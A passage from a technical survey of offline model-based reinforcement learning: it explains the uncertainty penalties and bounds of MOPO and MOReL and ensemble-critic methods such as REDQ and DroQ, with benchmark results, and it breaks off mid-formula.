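Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return. Taken literally, the bound favours rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured model error as the policy changed and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. A revised bound that uses the error under the current policy favours short, nonzero rollouts if that error is low enough.

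Learning from a model helps offline even without a penalty. In *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), MBPO averaged 23.5 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 4.1 for SAC.

### How MOPO turns model error into a penalty

Yu and colleagues begin with an exact formula for how much a model's errors distort a policy's return. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its return inside the model, with the same reward function in both. Let V(s) be the return the policy would really earn from state s. For each state and action, define

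G(s, a) = E[ V(s′) ] under the model − E[ V(s′) ] in reality.

G is how much one wrong model prediction inflates the value of the next state. If the model predicts a state worth 50.1 and the real next state is worth 50, G is 0.1.

**The telescoping lemma.** Imagine running the policy in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on, and let Wⱼ be the expected return. Then W₀ is the true return, and Wⱼ approaches the model return as j grows. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in whether reality or the model supplies one transition, so their difference is γʲ⁺¹ times the expected G at that step. When these differences are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

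Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σⱼ γʲ E[ G(sⱼ, aⱼ) ].

This sum is over the states the policy visits inside the model, so the algorithm can generate them without the real environment. At γ = 0.99, a model that overestimates the next state's value by 0.1 at every step overstates the return by 9.9.

**The bound on the value gap.** The algorithm cannot calculate G, because it knows neither V nor the real next state. But if rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), and so

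|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) · D(s, a),

where D is the total variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution of the next state. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. (Yu and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −r_max and r_max, but under the usual definition of total variation that case needs an extra factor of 2.)

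**The admissible error estimator.** Suppose a function u(s, a) is never smaller than D(s, a). Yu and colleagues call such a function admissible, and subtract it from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), with λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ).

Let J̃(π) be the policy's return inside the model with this penalised reward. The lemma and the bound imply that J̃(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. A policy therefore gains nothing by exploiting a model error, because the penalty is at least as large as the most the error could add.

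**Theorem 4.4.** Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then for every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π), where ε(π) = Σⱼ γʲ E[ u(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

is the total estimated error along π's path through the model. The proof is short:

1. J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂), because the penalised return is a lower bound.
2. J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π), because π̂ maximises the penalised return.
3. J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π). The penalty takes away λε(π), and the model may also underrate π by as much again.

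Suppose one policy has a true return of 60 and a total penalty λε of 5, while another has a true return of 90 and a penalty of 30. Subtracting twice the penalty from each return gives 50 and 30, so the theorem guarantees that π̂ earns at least 50. The model learned from the transitions of the policy that collected the data, so that policy should have a small ε, and π̂ should do at least about as well as it does. A more distant policy improves the guarantee only if its extra return is more than twice its extra penalty.

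An admissible u must be large enough to bound the model's error, but it need not track that error. A constant u = 1 is always admissible. In a task of fixed length, it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the learned policy exploits the model as before. The lower bound still holds, but it is too low to be useful. In a task that ends when the robot falls, a penalty this large would make falling early the best plan. The theorem therefore justifies a penalty that tracks model error closely, but gives little support to caution in general.

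### How MOReL stops at unknown actions

MOReL ends a rollout when the model becomes unreliable. It treats a state-action pair as known if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. A pair without this guarantee is unknown even if the model happens to be accurate there.

Kidambi and colleagues then build a pessimistic version of the model. It follows the model's predictions after a known pair, but after an unknown pair it moves to an extra state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

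Theorem 1 compares a policy's return in this pessimistic model, J_P(π), with its true return. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, and κ = R_max,

J_P(π) ≥ J(π) − A − B − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · E[ γᵀ ]

J_P(π) ≤ J(π) + A + B

where

- A = 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the real and estimated starting states,
- B = 2γ R_max α/(1 − γ)² accounts for errors on known pairs,
- T is the hitting time, the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment (infinite if it never does).

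The upper bound limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting model errors, because the pessimistic return exceeds the true return by at most A + B, however wrong the model is about unknown pairs. The hitting time appears only in the lower bound because moving to HALT can never raise a policy's return.

The effect of HALT depends strongly on when the policy reaches it. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the hitting-time term is about 181 if the first unknown action comes after 10 steps, 73 after 100 steps, and 1.3 after 500.

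With more data, A and B shrink towards zero, and the remaining loss depends on how soon the optimal policy would take an unknown action. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the end, where the dataset omits most of the actions that lead there. Any method has to guess those actions, and a wrong guess can send the agent back along the chain.

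### A soft penalty or a hard threshold

Suppose a familiar route earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 50 at γ = 0.99. According to the model, a shortcut earns 1 per step, for a return of 100, but its first two steps are uncertain. If MOPO's penalty is 3 on each of those steps, the shortcut is still worth about 94 and the policy takes it. If MOReL's detector marks the first step as unknown, the shortcut is worth 1 − 99 = −98 and the policy stays on the familiar route.

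Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of the soft penalty, since a policy may take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That helps if the model correctly predicts the states beyond the gap, but if the robot would fall on the first step, MOReL's caution is justified. MOReL applies no penalty below its threshold, however, so the policy can still exploit moderate errors there.

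A strict threshold also makes training harder, because small changes to the policy can abruptly end a rollout. Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper, setting it as a multiple of the largest disagreement found anywhere in the dataset:

| Threshold | True return |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 × largest disagreement | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × | 3,360 |
| 1.0 × | 3,596 |
| 5.0 × | 3,028 |
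| No threshold | 2,810 |

The strictest threshold did worse than no threshold. These runs used a HALT reward of zero. Ending the rollout was enough of a deterrent because progress in these tasks earns positive rewards, which a policy loses if it stops early.

### How loose the guarantees are

Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the discount is 0.99, so the maximum return is 100. Suppose also that the model is very accurate, with a total variation error of 0.01 everywhere.

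For MOPO, λ = 0.99 × 1/(1 − 0.99) = 99, and the penalty is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 per step. A policy that earns the full reward at every step has a penalised return of 1 instead of 100. Theorem 4.4 allows a loss of up to 2λε = 198. The matching term in MOReL's bound, B with α = 0.01, is also 198, and both exceed the maximum return of 100. To bring B down to 10, α would have to be about 0.0005.

The bounds are this loose because they assume that any wrong prediction can turn the best possible future into the worst. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, appears twice, once for the number of steps on which the model can err and once for the reward that each error can lose.

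The problem is worse on the usual benchmarks. As Benechehab and colleagues point out, the simulated robots are deterministic, so the real next state is a single point. A Gaussian distribution gives any single point zero probability, so its total variation distance from the truth is 1, however accurate its mean. Any admissible estimator must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, and MOReL's detector has to mark every state-action pair as unknown for any α below 1.

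Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this by replacing total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which for deterministic predictions is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. The penalty coefficient then depends on how sharply the true value can change between neighbouring states, which they concede is generally impossible to verify.

### What the code measures instead

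MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every component of the next state and reward. To compute the penalty u(s, a), MOPO combines each member's standard deviations across all components and takes the largest result. This penalty does not compare the members' predictions, so it does not measure disagreement. Benechehab and colleagues label it "max aleatory" because a network's predicted standard deviation nominally describes randomness in the environment.

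MOReL trains four networks and measures their disagreement as the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions. It marks a state-action pair as unknown when this distance exceeds a threshold.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose four models predict a robot's next velocity:

| Predicted means | Predicted standard deviations | MOPO's measure | MOReL's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
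| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 each | 0.1 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 each | 2 | 0 |

MOPO's choice still has some justification. In a deterministic simulator, all prediction error comes from the model, and the network learns to predict a larger standard deviation for transitions it fits poorly. However, nothing trains it to predict a larger standard deviation far from the data.

Neither measure bounds the total variation distance, so the guarantees do not apply to either one. Four networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and a single network can make a wrong prediction with high confidence. How well either measure tracks the model's real error has to be tested by experiment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees. They tune λ, using values from 0.5 to 5 on D4RL. Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold at the dataset's average disagreement plus a tuned multiple of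 its standard deviation.

The theorems hold for any function that bounds the model error, whether or not it comes from an ensemble. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept MOPO's penalised reward but based the penalty on how rare the predicted next state and action are in the dataset. They proved a similar guarantee by assuming that model error grows with rarity. Benechehab and colleagues kept MOPO's algorithm but replaced its ensemble with a single network that predicts the next state one component at a time, each given the previous ones. With well-calibrated uncertainty, this network outperformed ensembles on D4RL.

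### Results on D4RL and on new tasks

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets with six seeds. Kidambi and colleagues later ran MOReL on the same 12 with three seeds. The normalised scores, with plain imitation of the recorded actions for comparison, were:

| Dataset | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-random | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| hopper-random | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
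| walker2d-random | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| hopper-medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
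| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |

MOPO beat MBPO, its unpenalised counterpart, on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was hopper-medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. Imitation alone scored 111.9 there, so the dataset contained almost everything a good policy needed. A penalty that applied only where data was missing should have barely affected the expert's transitions, so this result is evidence against MOPO's measure of uncertainty.

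In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison, MOReL averaged 64.4, CQL 54.9 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four HalfCheetah datasets, so MOReL's lead over it came entirely from Hopper and Walker2d. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. MOPO learns the reward function and trains SAC on rollouts of one or five steps, whereas MOReL is given the reward function and trains its policy with a policy-gradient method on rollouts of up to 400 or 500 steps.

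Kidambi and colleagues also tested MOReL on an older benchmark that combined four robots with five ways of adding noise to the policy that collected the data. MOReL had the best result in 12 of the 20 combinations, including all ten for Hopper and the four-legged Ant, but none for HalfCheetah.

The strongest evidence for MOPO comes from tasks that no policy in the data had tried to solve. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah policy learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. In a second task, they took data from an Ant learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. These are the average returns:

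| Method | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best episode in the dataset | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| SAC | −3,588 | −966 |
| MBPO | 2,971 | 14 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |

MOPO more than doubled the return of the best recorded jump, which a method that stays close to the data could hardly do. But its ability to generalise was limited. The Ant's return at 45 degrees was 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it was 841, compared with 1,954, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

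### Would the true model error make a better penalty?

If the penalty works by tracking model error, then penalising the actual error should work better still. Yu and colleagues tested this where the simulator let them calculate the distance between the predicted and the real next state. They also tried ensemble disagreement, measured as the largest distance of any member's prediction from the ensemble mean:

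| Penalty | halfcheetah-medium-replay | walker2d-medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

On halfcheetah-medium-replay, MOPO's penalty did not change the average return, although it reduced the variation between seeds. A more accurate penalty, based on the true model error, raised the return by 9%. On halfcheetah-jump, using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used, and the true error did slightly worse than MOPO's estimate.

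Yu and colleagues conclude that their estimate is nearly as good as the true error. The results could also mean that any penalty of roughly the right size works on these tasks. The experiment did not include a penalty of the same average size that ignored model error, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The scores also vary considerably. MBPO, which is essentially MOPO without the penalty, earned 2,971 on halfcheetah-jump, while the unpenalised version of MOPO earned −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625.

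### Model-based methods in 2025 and 2026

MOPO now scores much higher than it did in 2020. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) list results for 12 datasets from the second version of D4RL's robot tasks, including these averages:

| Method | What it penalises | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | critic estimates for actions outside the data | 61.6 |
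| MOPO | predicted standard deviation | 70.3 |
| EDAC | critic disagreement | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | disagreement between the training targets that different models imply | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | nothing | 80.1 |

MOPO scores 81.6 on hopper-medium-expert in this list, up from 23.7, so its original failure there was probably not inherent in the method. VIPO, another conservative model-based method, has the highest average, at 83.6.

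NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' own algorithm, trains 100 models and gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to whichever model turns out to be right. It has no penalty for disagreement, but it ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The same threshold worked best for MOReL on Hopper. MOReL sends the policy to the HALT state at that point, whereas NEUBAY uses the critic to estimate the remaining return.

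Ni and colleagues also added a penalty on disagreement to NEUBAY. A penalty weight of 0.2 barely changed the average score (80.4), but a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8, but even the smallest weight lowered the average on four maze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

D4RL no longer separates the best methods well. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench, a newer and harder collection of movement and manipulation tasks. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) tested model-based methods on three long tasks adapted from OGBench, with datasets of 100 million transitions. MOPO and MOBILE had a success rate of 0% on all three.

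Park and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to errors that accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time. A penalty can at best identify where the model is unreliable, but it cannot correct these errors. If every route to the goal passes through unreliable states, the policy has no acceptable route left. Their method, MAC, uses no uncertainty penalty. It predicts the result of ten actions at once and considers only actions that an imitation policy would propose. MAC solved 99% of the long puzzle tasks and 30% of the tasks with eight cubes. In the giant maze for a humanoid robot it also scored 0%, while the best method without a model reached 82%.

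Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, go further and predict the state any number of steps ahead in a single prediction. They also use no uncertainty penalty, and instead keep the policy close to the recorded actions. On 100 OGBench tasks, their average success rate was 14% higher than the strongest competitor's.

Training inside a fixed model has also been used for practical problems. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) describes a soft robot policy trained entirely inside a learned model. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to incentive payments in advertising.

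## The case for using an ensemble to control bias: REDQ

SAC-N, EDAC, MOPO and MOReL work as intended only if their measure of uncertainty is high where the predictions are wrong. REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning), an online algorithm, requires less of its ensemble. Chen and colleagues use ten critics to keep the bias of the value estimates (the estimate minus the true value) small on average and similar across actions. A policy can learn well from estimates that are all wrong by about the same amount, because it only has to pick the best action.

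### Why an even bias does little harm

A critic's bias can mislead the policy when it differs between actions, even if it averages to zero. If two actions in the same state have true values of 10 and 9, a critic that underestimates both by 3 estimates them at 7 and 6 and still ranks them correctly. A critic that underestimates the better action by 1 and overestimates the worse one by 1 has an average bias of zero, but it estimates them at 9 and 10, so the policy learns the wrong action. A uniform bias is also harmless to a policy that follows the critic's gradient with respect to the action, since adding the same constant to every estimate leaves that gradient unchanged.

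Chen and colleagues therefore consider the spread of the bias just as important as its average, which earlier studies had mostly reported. The average still matters because it accumulates through the training targets.

### The update-to-data ratio

The update-to-data ratio is the number of critic updates per environment step. Standard SAC has a ratio of 1, while MBPO, the model-based method that MOPO builds on, uses 20 to 40. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, which is useful when steps are slow or expensive, as on a physical robot.

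Raising the ratio also lets critic errors spread further, because each extra update trains the critics towards targets that contain their own estimates before the policy has collected data that could correct them. On the four-legged Ant, Chen and colleagues found that SAC improved slightly at ratios of 5 and 10 but did much worse at 20, where both the average and the spread of its bias were larger and less stable. With very little data, SAC at a ratio of 20 could diverge, so they collected 5,000 random steps before training any of their algorithms.

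Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) examined an extreme case of this failure in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random transitions from a simple simulated task and trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates with no new data. Although SAC takes the minimum of two critics, its value estimates grew to extreme sizes, even for recorded actions. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have left the estimates for recorded actions accurate. When they added a loss that kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the estimates diverged much less, which suggests that the problem begins with overestimates of unfamiliar actions. They suspect that the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, then amplifies the errors.

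A high ratio thus makes online learning resemble offline learning for a while. The difference is that new data eventually arrives.

### The algorithm

REDQ has three settings: the number of critics N, the number of critics M that enter each training target, and the update-to-data ratio G. The standard values are N = 10, M = 2 and G = 20. After each step in the environment, the algorithm repeats the following 20 times:

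1. Draw a batch of 256 transitions from all the data collected so far.
2. Pick two of the ten critics at random. Call this pair P.
3. Compute one shared target for each transition, y = r + γ [ min_{j ∈ P} Q′ⱼ(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | s′) ].
4. Move all ten critics towards y, and then update their slow copies Q′ⱼ.

The policy then takes a single step to increase

(1/N) Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) − β log π(a | s).

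REDQ makes 200 critic updates per environment step, compared with two for ordinary SAC, but both make only one policy update. With N = M = 2 and G = 1, REDQ reduces to the algorithm it builds on, such as SAC.

REDQ's policy objective does not penalize actions on which the critics disagree. If three critics value an unfamiliar action at 8, 6 and 4 and a familiar one at about 5, REDQ's policy favors the unfamiliar action because its mean value is 6, while SAC-N's favors the familiar one because the unfamiliar action's minimum value is only 4.

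Disagreement does affect the training targets. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so over all possible pairs the target uses, on average,

Q̄ − δ/2,

where Q̄ is the ensemble mean and δ is the average gap between two critics. For estimates of 8, 6 and 4, δ is 2.67 and the target uses 4.67. Actions that lead to such a state therefore look somewhat worse. But this reduction does not grow with the size of the ensemble, whereas a minimum over all the critics falls further with each one added.

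### What the theorems establish

Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified version of REDQ with a finite list of actions and a table of values in place of neural networks. Its target is r + γ maxₐ′ min_{j ∈ P} Qⱼ(s′, a′), where P is a random set of M critics. They assume that the critics' errors average zero, are independent across critics and actions, and have the same distribution for every critic. The bias that one update introduces is then

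Z = γ ( maxₐ′ min_{j ∈ P} Qⱼ(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ),

with Q the true value.

**Theorem 1** makes four statements about the expected value of Z:

- For a fixed M, it does not depend on N, because every set of M critics has the same distribution of errors.
- For M = 1, it is zero or positive, since the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average.
- It never rises as M increases, because adding a critic to a minimum cannot raise it.
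- If the errors have an upper limit, it is negative once M is large enough.

A small example shows how M sets the bias. Two actions are both truly worth 0, and each critic's estimate of each action is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With M = 1, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the expected maximum is +0.5. With M = 2, an action's minimum is +1 only if both critics say so, which has a probability of 1/4. The chance that at least one of the two actions reaches +1 is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and the expected maximum is 7/16 − 9/16 = −0.125. The table extends the calculation, leaving out the factor γ:

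| Critics in the minimum (M) | Two actions | Ten actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −0.125 | +0.89 |
| 3 | −0.53 | +0.47 |
| 4 | −0.76 | −0.05 |

With two actions, M = 2 removes almost all of the bias, but with ten actions it still leaves a large overestimate and M = 4 works best. The best M depends on the problem, and the theorem does not determine it. REDQ uses M = 2 by default because it worked well in experiments.

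Theorem 2 concerns a variant that averages the target over every possible set of M critics instead of using one random set. If the target from a single set has variance v, the average has variance at most about M²v/N for a large ensemble of N critics, so its variance shrinks to zero as the ensemble grows. This is because two random sets from a large ensemble rarely share a critic, and sets with no critic in common have independent errors.

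Together, the theorems show that M sets the average bias and N reduces the variance, so the two can be adjusted separately. In the earlier *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) take the minimum over the whole ensemble, so M always equals N and there is only one control. They prove that, with ten actions and errors spread evenly between −τ and τ, the expected bias falls from +0.82γτ with one critic towards −γτ as the number of critics grows. Some ensemble size in between brings the bias close to zero, but adding more critics to reduce the variance further makes the estimates too low.

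The theorems assume that the critics' errors are independent, which is not true in practice for REDQ or SAC-N. Neither theorem proves that the bias is uniform across actions. The argument for uniform bias is that averaging ten independent errors cuts their standard deviation by about two thirds, but averaging does not reduce an error that all ten critics share.

### Experiments on four simulated robots

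Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds each. These are the average returns halfway through training and at the end, with MBPO and REDQ at a ratio of 20 and SAC at its usual ratio of 1:

| Task and steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, 62,000 | 594 | 1,919 | 3,278 |
| Hopper, 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d, 150,000 | 760 | 3,308 | 3,544 |
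| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant, 150,000 | 1,245 | 4,388 | 4,803 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid, 150,000 | 674 | 1,604 | 2,641 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

REDQ uses no dynamics model, yet it matched or beat MBPO everywhere except at the end of training on Ant. MBPO also took roughly 75% longer to run. REDQ needed 116,000 steps to reach a return of 3,500 on Hopper, compared with 933,000 for SAC.

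SAC made far fewer updates than REDQ, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the ensemble. Two further algorithms isolate the ensemble's effect by using the same ratio as REDQ, 20. One was SAC, which takes the minimum of two critics in the target, and the other used the average of ten critics. On Ant, averaging ten critics did much better than SAC, and REDQ learned significantly faster than either.

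To measure bias, Chen and colleagues paused training and ran the current policy from random starting states. For every state and action it visited, they took the ensemble's average estimate and subtracted the discounted return that followed. They divided these differences by the size of the average return, so that results from early and late in training were comparable, and then computed their mean and standard deviation. REDQ had a small, nearly constant underestimate for most of training, and the standard deviation stayed close to zero.

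The best evidence that an even bias matters comes from two tasks where REDQ did not have the smallest average bias. On Ant, using the plain average of ten critics gave an average bias slightly closer to zero, as did SAC with a ratio of 20 on Humanoid. Both methods had a more uneven bias than REDQ and learned more slowly.

The measurement does not quite test the original argument, though. It covers only the actions the policy takes, usually one per state, whereas the argument concerns different actions in the same state. A critic could have an even bias across the actions the policy takes and still overrate one it has not tried. Good performance may also be partly the cause of the even bias, since a robot that already walks steadily visits similar states, where the critic's errors are likely to be similar.

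### Too many critics in the minimum

Chen and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on Ant. Larger ensembles generally gave a more even bias and higher returns, and five critics were already much better than two. Increasing M lowered the average bias, as Theorem 1 predicts, and M = 2 worked best. Larger values made the estimates so low that the policy had difficulty learning.

Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble, as in Maxmin Q-learning, made training unstable once the ensemble had more than three critics. The estimates became highly negative, and the negative bias accumulated quickly. This variant changed only the training target and still updated the policy using the ensemble mean, so pessimism in the target was enough to make learning fail.

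The random choice of critics mattered less. Dividing the ten critics into five fixed pairs and drawing one pair at random for each update worked about as well as drawing any two critics. The variant from Theorem 2, which averages over all pairs, did much worse on Ant and had mixed results on the other tasks, although its target has less variance. Chen and colleagues suggest that some randomness may reduce overfitting early in training or help the policy explore.

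### Why the same minimum helps offline

SAC-N takes its minimum over as many as 500 critics and does well on fixed datasets. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, ran SAC-N online against REDQ, giving both ten critics, a ratio of 20 and 300,000 steps. The average returns over ten seeds (leaving out the best and worst results) were:

| Task | REDQ | SAC-N |
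| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,828 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,678 | 5,425 |
| Hopper | 3,415 | 2,063 |
| Humanoid | 5,404 | 5,341 |
| Walker2d | 4,749 | 1,035 |

SAC-N almost kept up on Humanoid but learned nothing on Ant. It also scored close to zero on several tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots.

Underestimation can limit exploration, because an online policy that underrates an action may never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Lan and colleagues show this in a problem with two states. From the first, an agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or move to the second, where each of eight actions gives a reward that averages 0.1 but varies widely at random. Moving to the second state is therefore the better choice. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the noisy actions, so it kept trying them and learned the best policy fastest. Double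 Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When the average reward was −0.1, Double Q-learning was the fastest, because avoiding the second state was now correct.

In offline learning, an optimistic estimate has no such benefit, because the policy cannot try anything.

The other reason is that the minimum affects more of the policy's path online than offline. When an offline policy stays near the recorded actions, the critics largely agree, so taking their minimum lowers the value estimate only slightly at each step. An online learner starts with a few thousand random steps and no good behaviour to stay close to. Its critics are likely to disagree about most of what the policy might do next, so the minimum lowers nearly every target, and 20 updates per step spread the reductions quickly. The highly negative estimates that Chen and colleagues measured fit this explanation,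 although their experiments do not separate it from the loss of exploration.

### Replacing ten critics with dropout

REDQ takes a lot of computation because it trains ten critics 20 times per step. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced DroQ, which reduces the ensemble to two critics. Each critic uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at every pass, followed by layer normalisation. Dropout makes a single network's estimates vary from pass to pass, much as estimates vary between members of an ensemble. DroQ uses the minimum of its two critics in the target and trains the policy to maximise their mean, as REDQ does.

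On the same four tasks, DroQ learned about as fast as REDQ overall. It did better on Hopper and slightly worse on Humanoid, and its bias was also similar. The savings on Ant were large:

| Method | Time per step (ms) | Parameters | Peak memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, ratio 20 | 888 | 152,578 | 73 |
| DroQ | 954 | 152,578 | 73 |
| REDQ, 10 critics | 2,336 | 752,650 | 241 |

REDQ with only five critics was still slower than DroQ and learned somewhat less well. But DroQ's returns on Ant and Humanoid fell significantly without dropout or without layer normalisation, and a single critic with dropout did worse than two.

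DroQ showed that fast online learning does not require ten separate critics. It did not settle whether a substitute for them is needed, because it uses dropout, which Hiraoka and colleagues regard as another way to represent uncertainty about the critic. Later methods without dropout answer that question more clearly.

### Stabilising the critic itself

If high update-to-data ratios fail because the critic's estimates diverge, changing the network may prevent the failure directly. Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's last layer of features to length 1, so that only the final linear layer could set the size of the estimates. In their test with 1,000 transitions, the estimates no longer diverged, and the policy began to learn as soon as new data arrived. On 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, this change with a ratio of 8 performed about as well as a common alternative, periodically resetting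 the networks, with a ratio of 32.

Changes to the network also worked better than pessimism in a larger comparison. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks with ten seeds each. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose, including taking the minimum of two critics. Adding pessimism to networks that already had such regularisation often lowered returns. Layer normalisation was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did poorly on a set of manipulation tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, worked better on those tasks. The 64 versions did not include REDQ, so the study is stronger evidence against routine pessimism than against large ensembles.

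CrossQ, a 2024 algorithm, challenged REDQ more directly. It uses wider critics with batch normalisation, which rescales each signal by its mean and spread over the current batch. Hiraoka and colleagues had found that batch normalisation did not help at high ratios. Recorded actions and the policy's own next actions have different statistics, so a critic that processes them separately rescales them differently. CrossQ avoids this by processing both in one batch. According to *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), CrossQ's developers reported better performance than REDQ and DroQ.

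CrossQ did not initially benefit from higher ratios. Batch normalisation makes a layer's output insensitive to the size of its weights, so the weights can keep growing, and updates of the same size then change the network less and less. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) solved this by also controlling the size of the weights. Over 15 tasks, learning became steadily faster as the ratio rose from 1 to 2 and 5. *XQC* (2025) combined batch and weight normalisation with critics that predict a distribution of returns. It had the best sample efficiency to that date across 70 tasks and used significantly fewer parameters than competing methods.

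Larger critics have also worked well with this kind of control. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) combined large, strongly regularised critics with optimistic exploration, the opposite of a disagreement penalty. Its algorithm, BRO, significantly outperformed the leading methods on 40 tasks and was the first without a dynamics model to learn nearly optimal policies for the dog and humanoid tasks.

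*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) even abandoned the high ratio. The algorithm collects data from 1,024 simulations at once and makes only two updates per 1,024 steps, about one ten-thousandth of REDQ's ratio. It compensates with batches of 2,048 transitions and networks of 2.5 million parameters, and it limits the size of weights, features and gradients to keep training stable. In simulators that run one environment at a time, it used a ratio of 1 and outperformed XQC and the other baselines across 40 tasks. FlashSAC still takes the minimum of two critics, as SAC does.

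### Learning how pessimistic to be

Other researchers have kept the ensemble and replaced REDQ's fixed rule. Werge and colleagues' algorithm, AEA (adaptive ensemble aggregation), uses all ten critics in every target:

Q̄ + κ_target δ,

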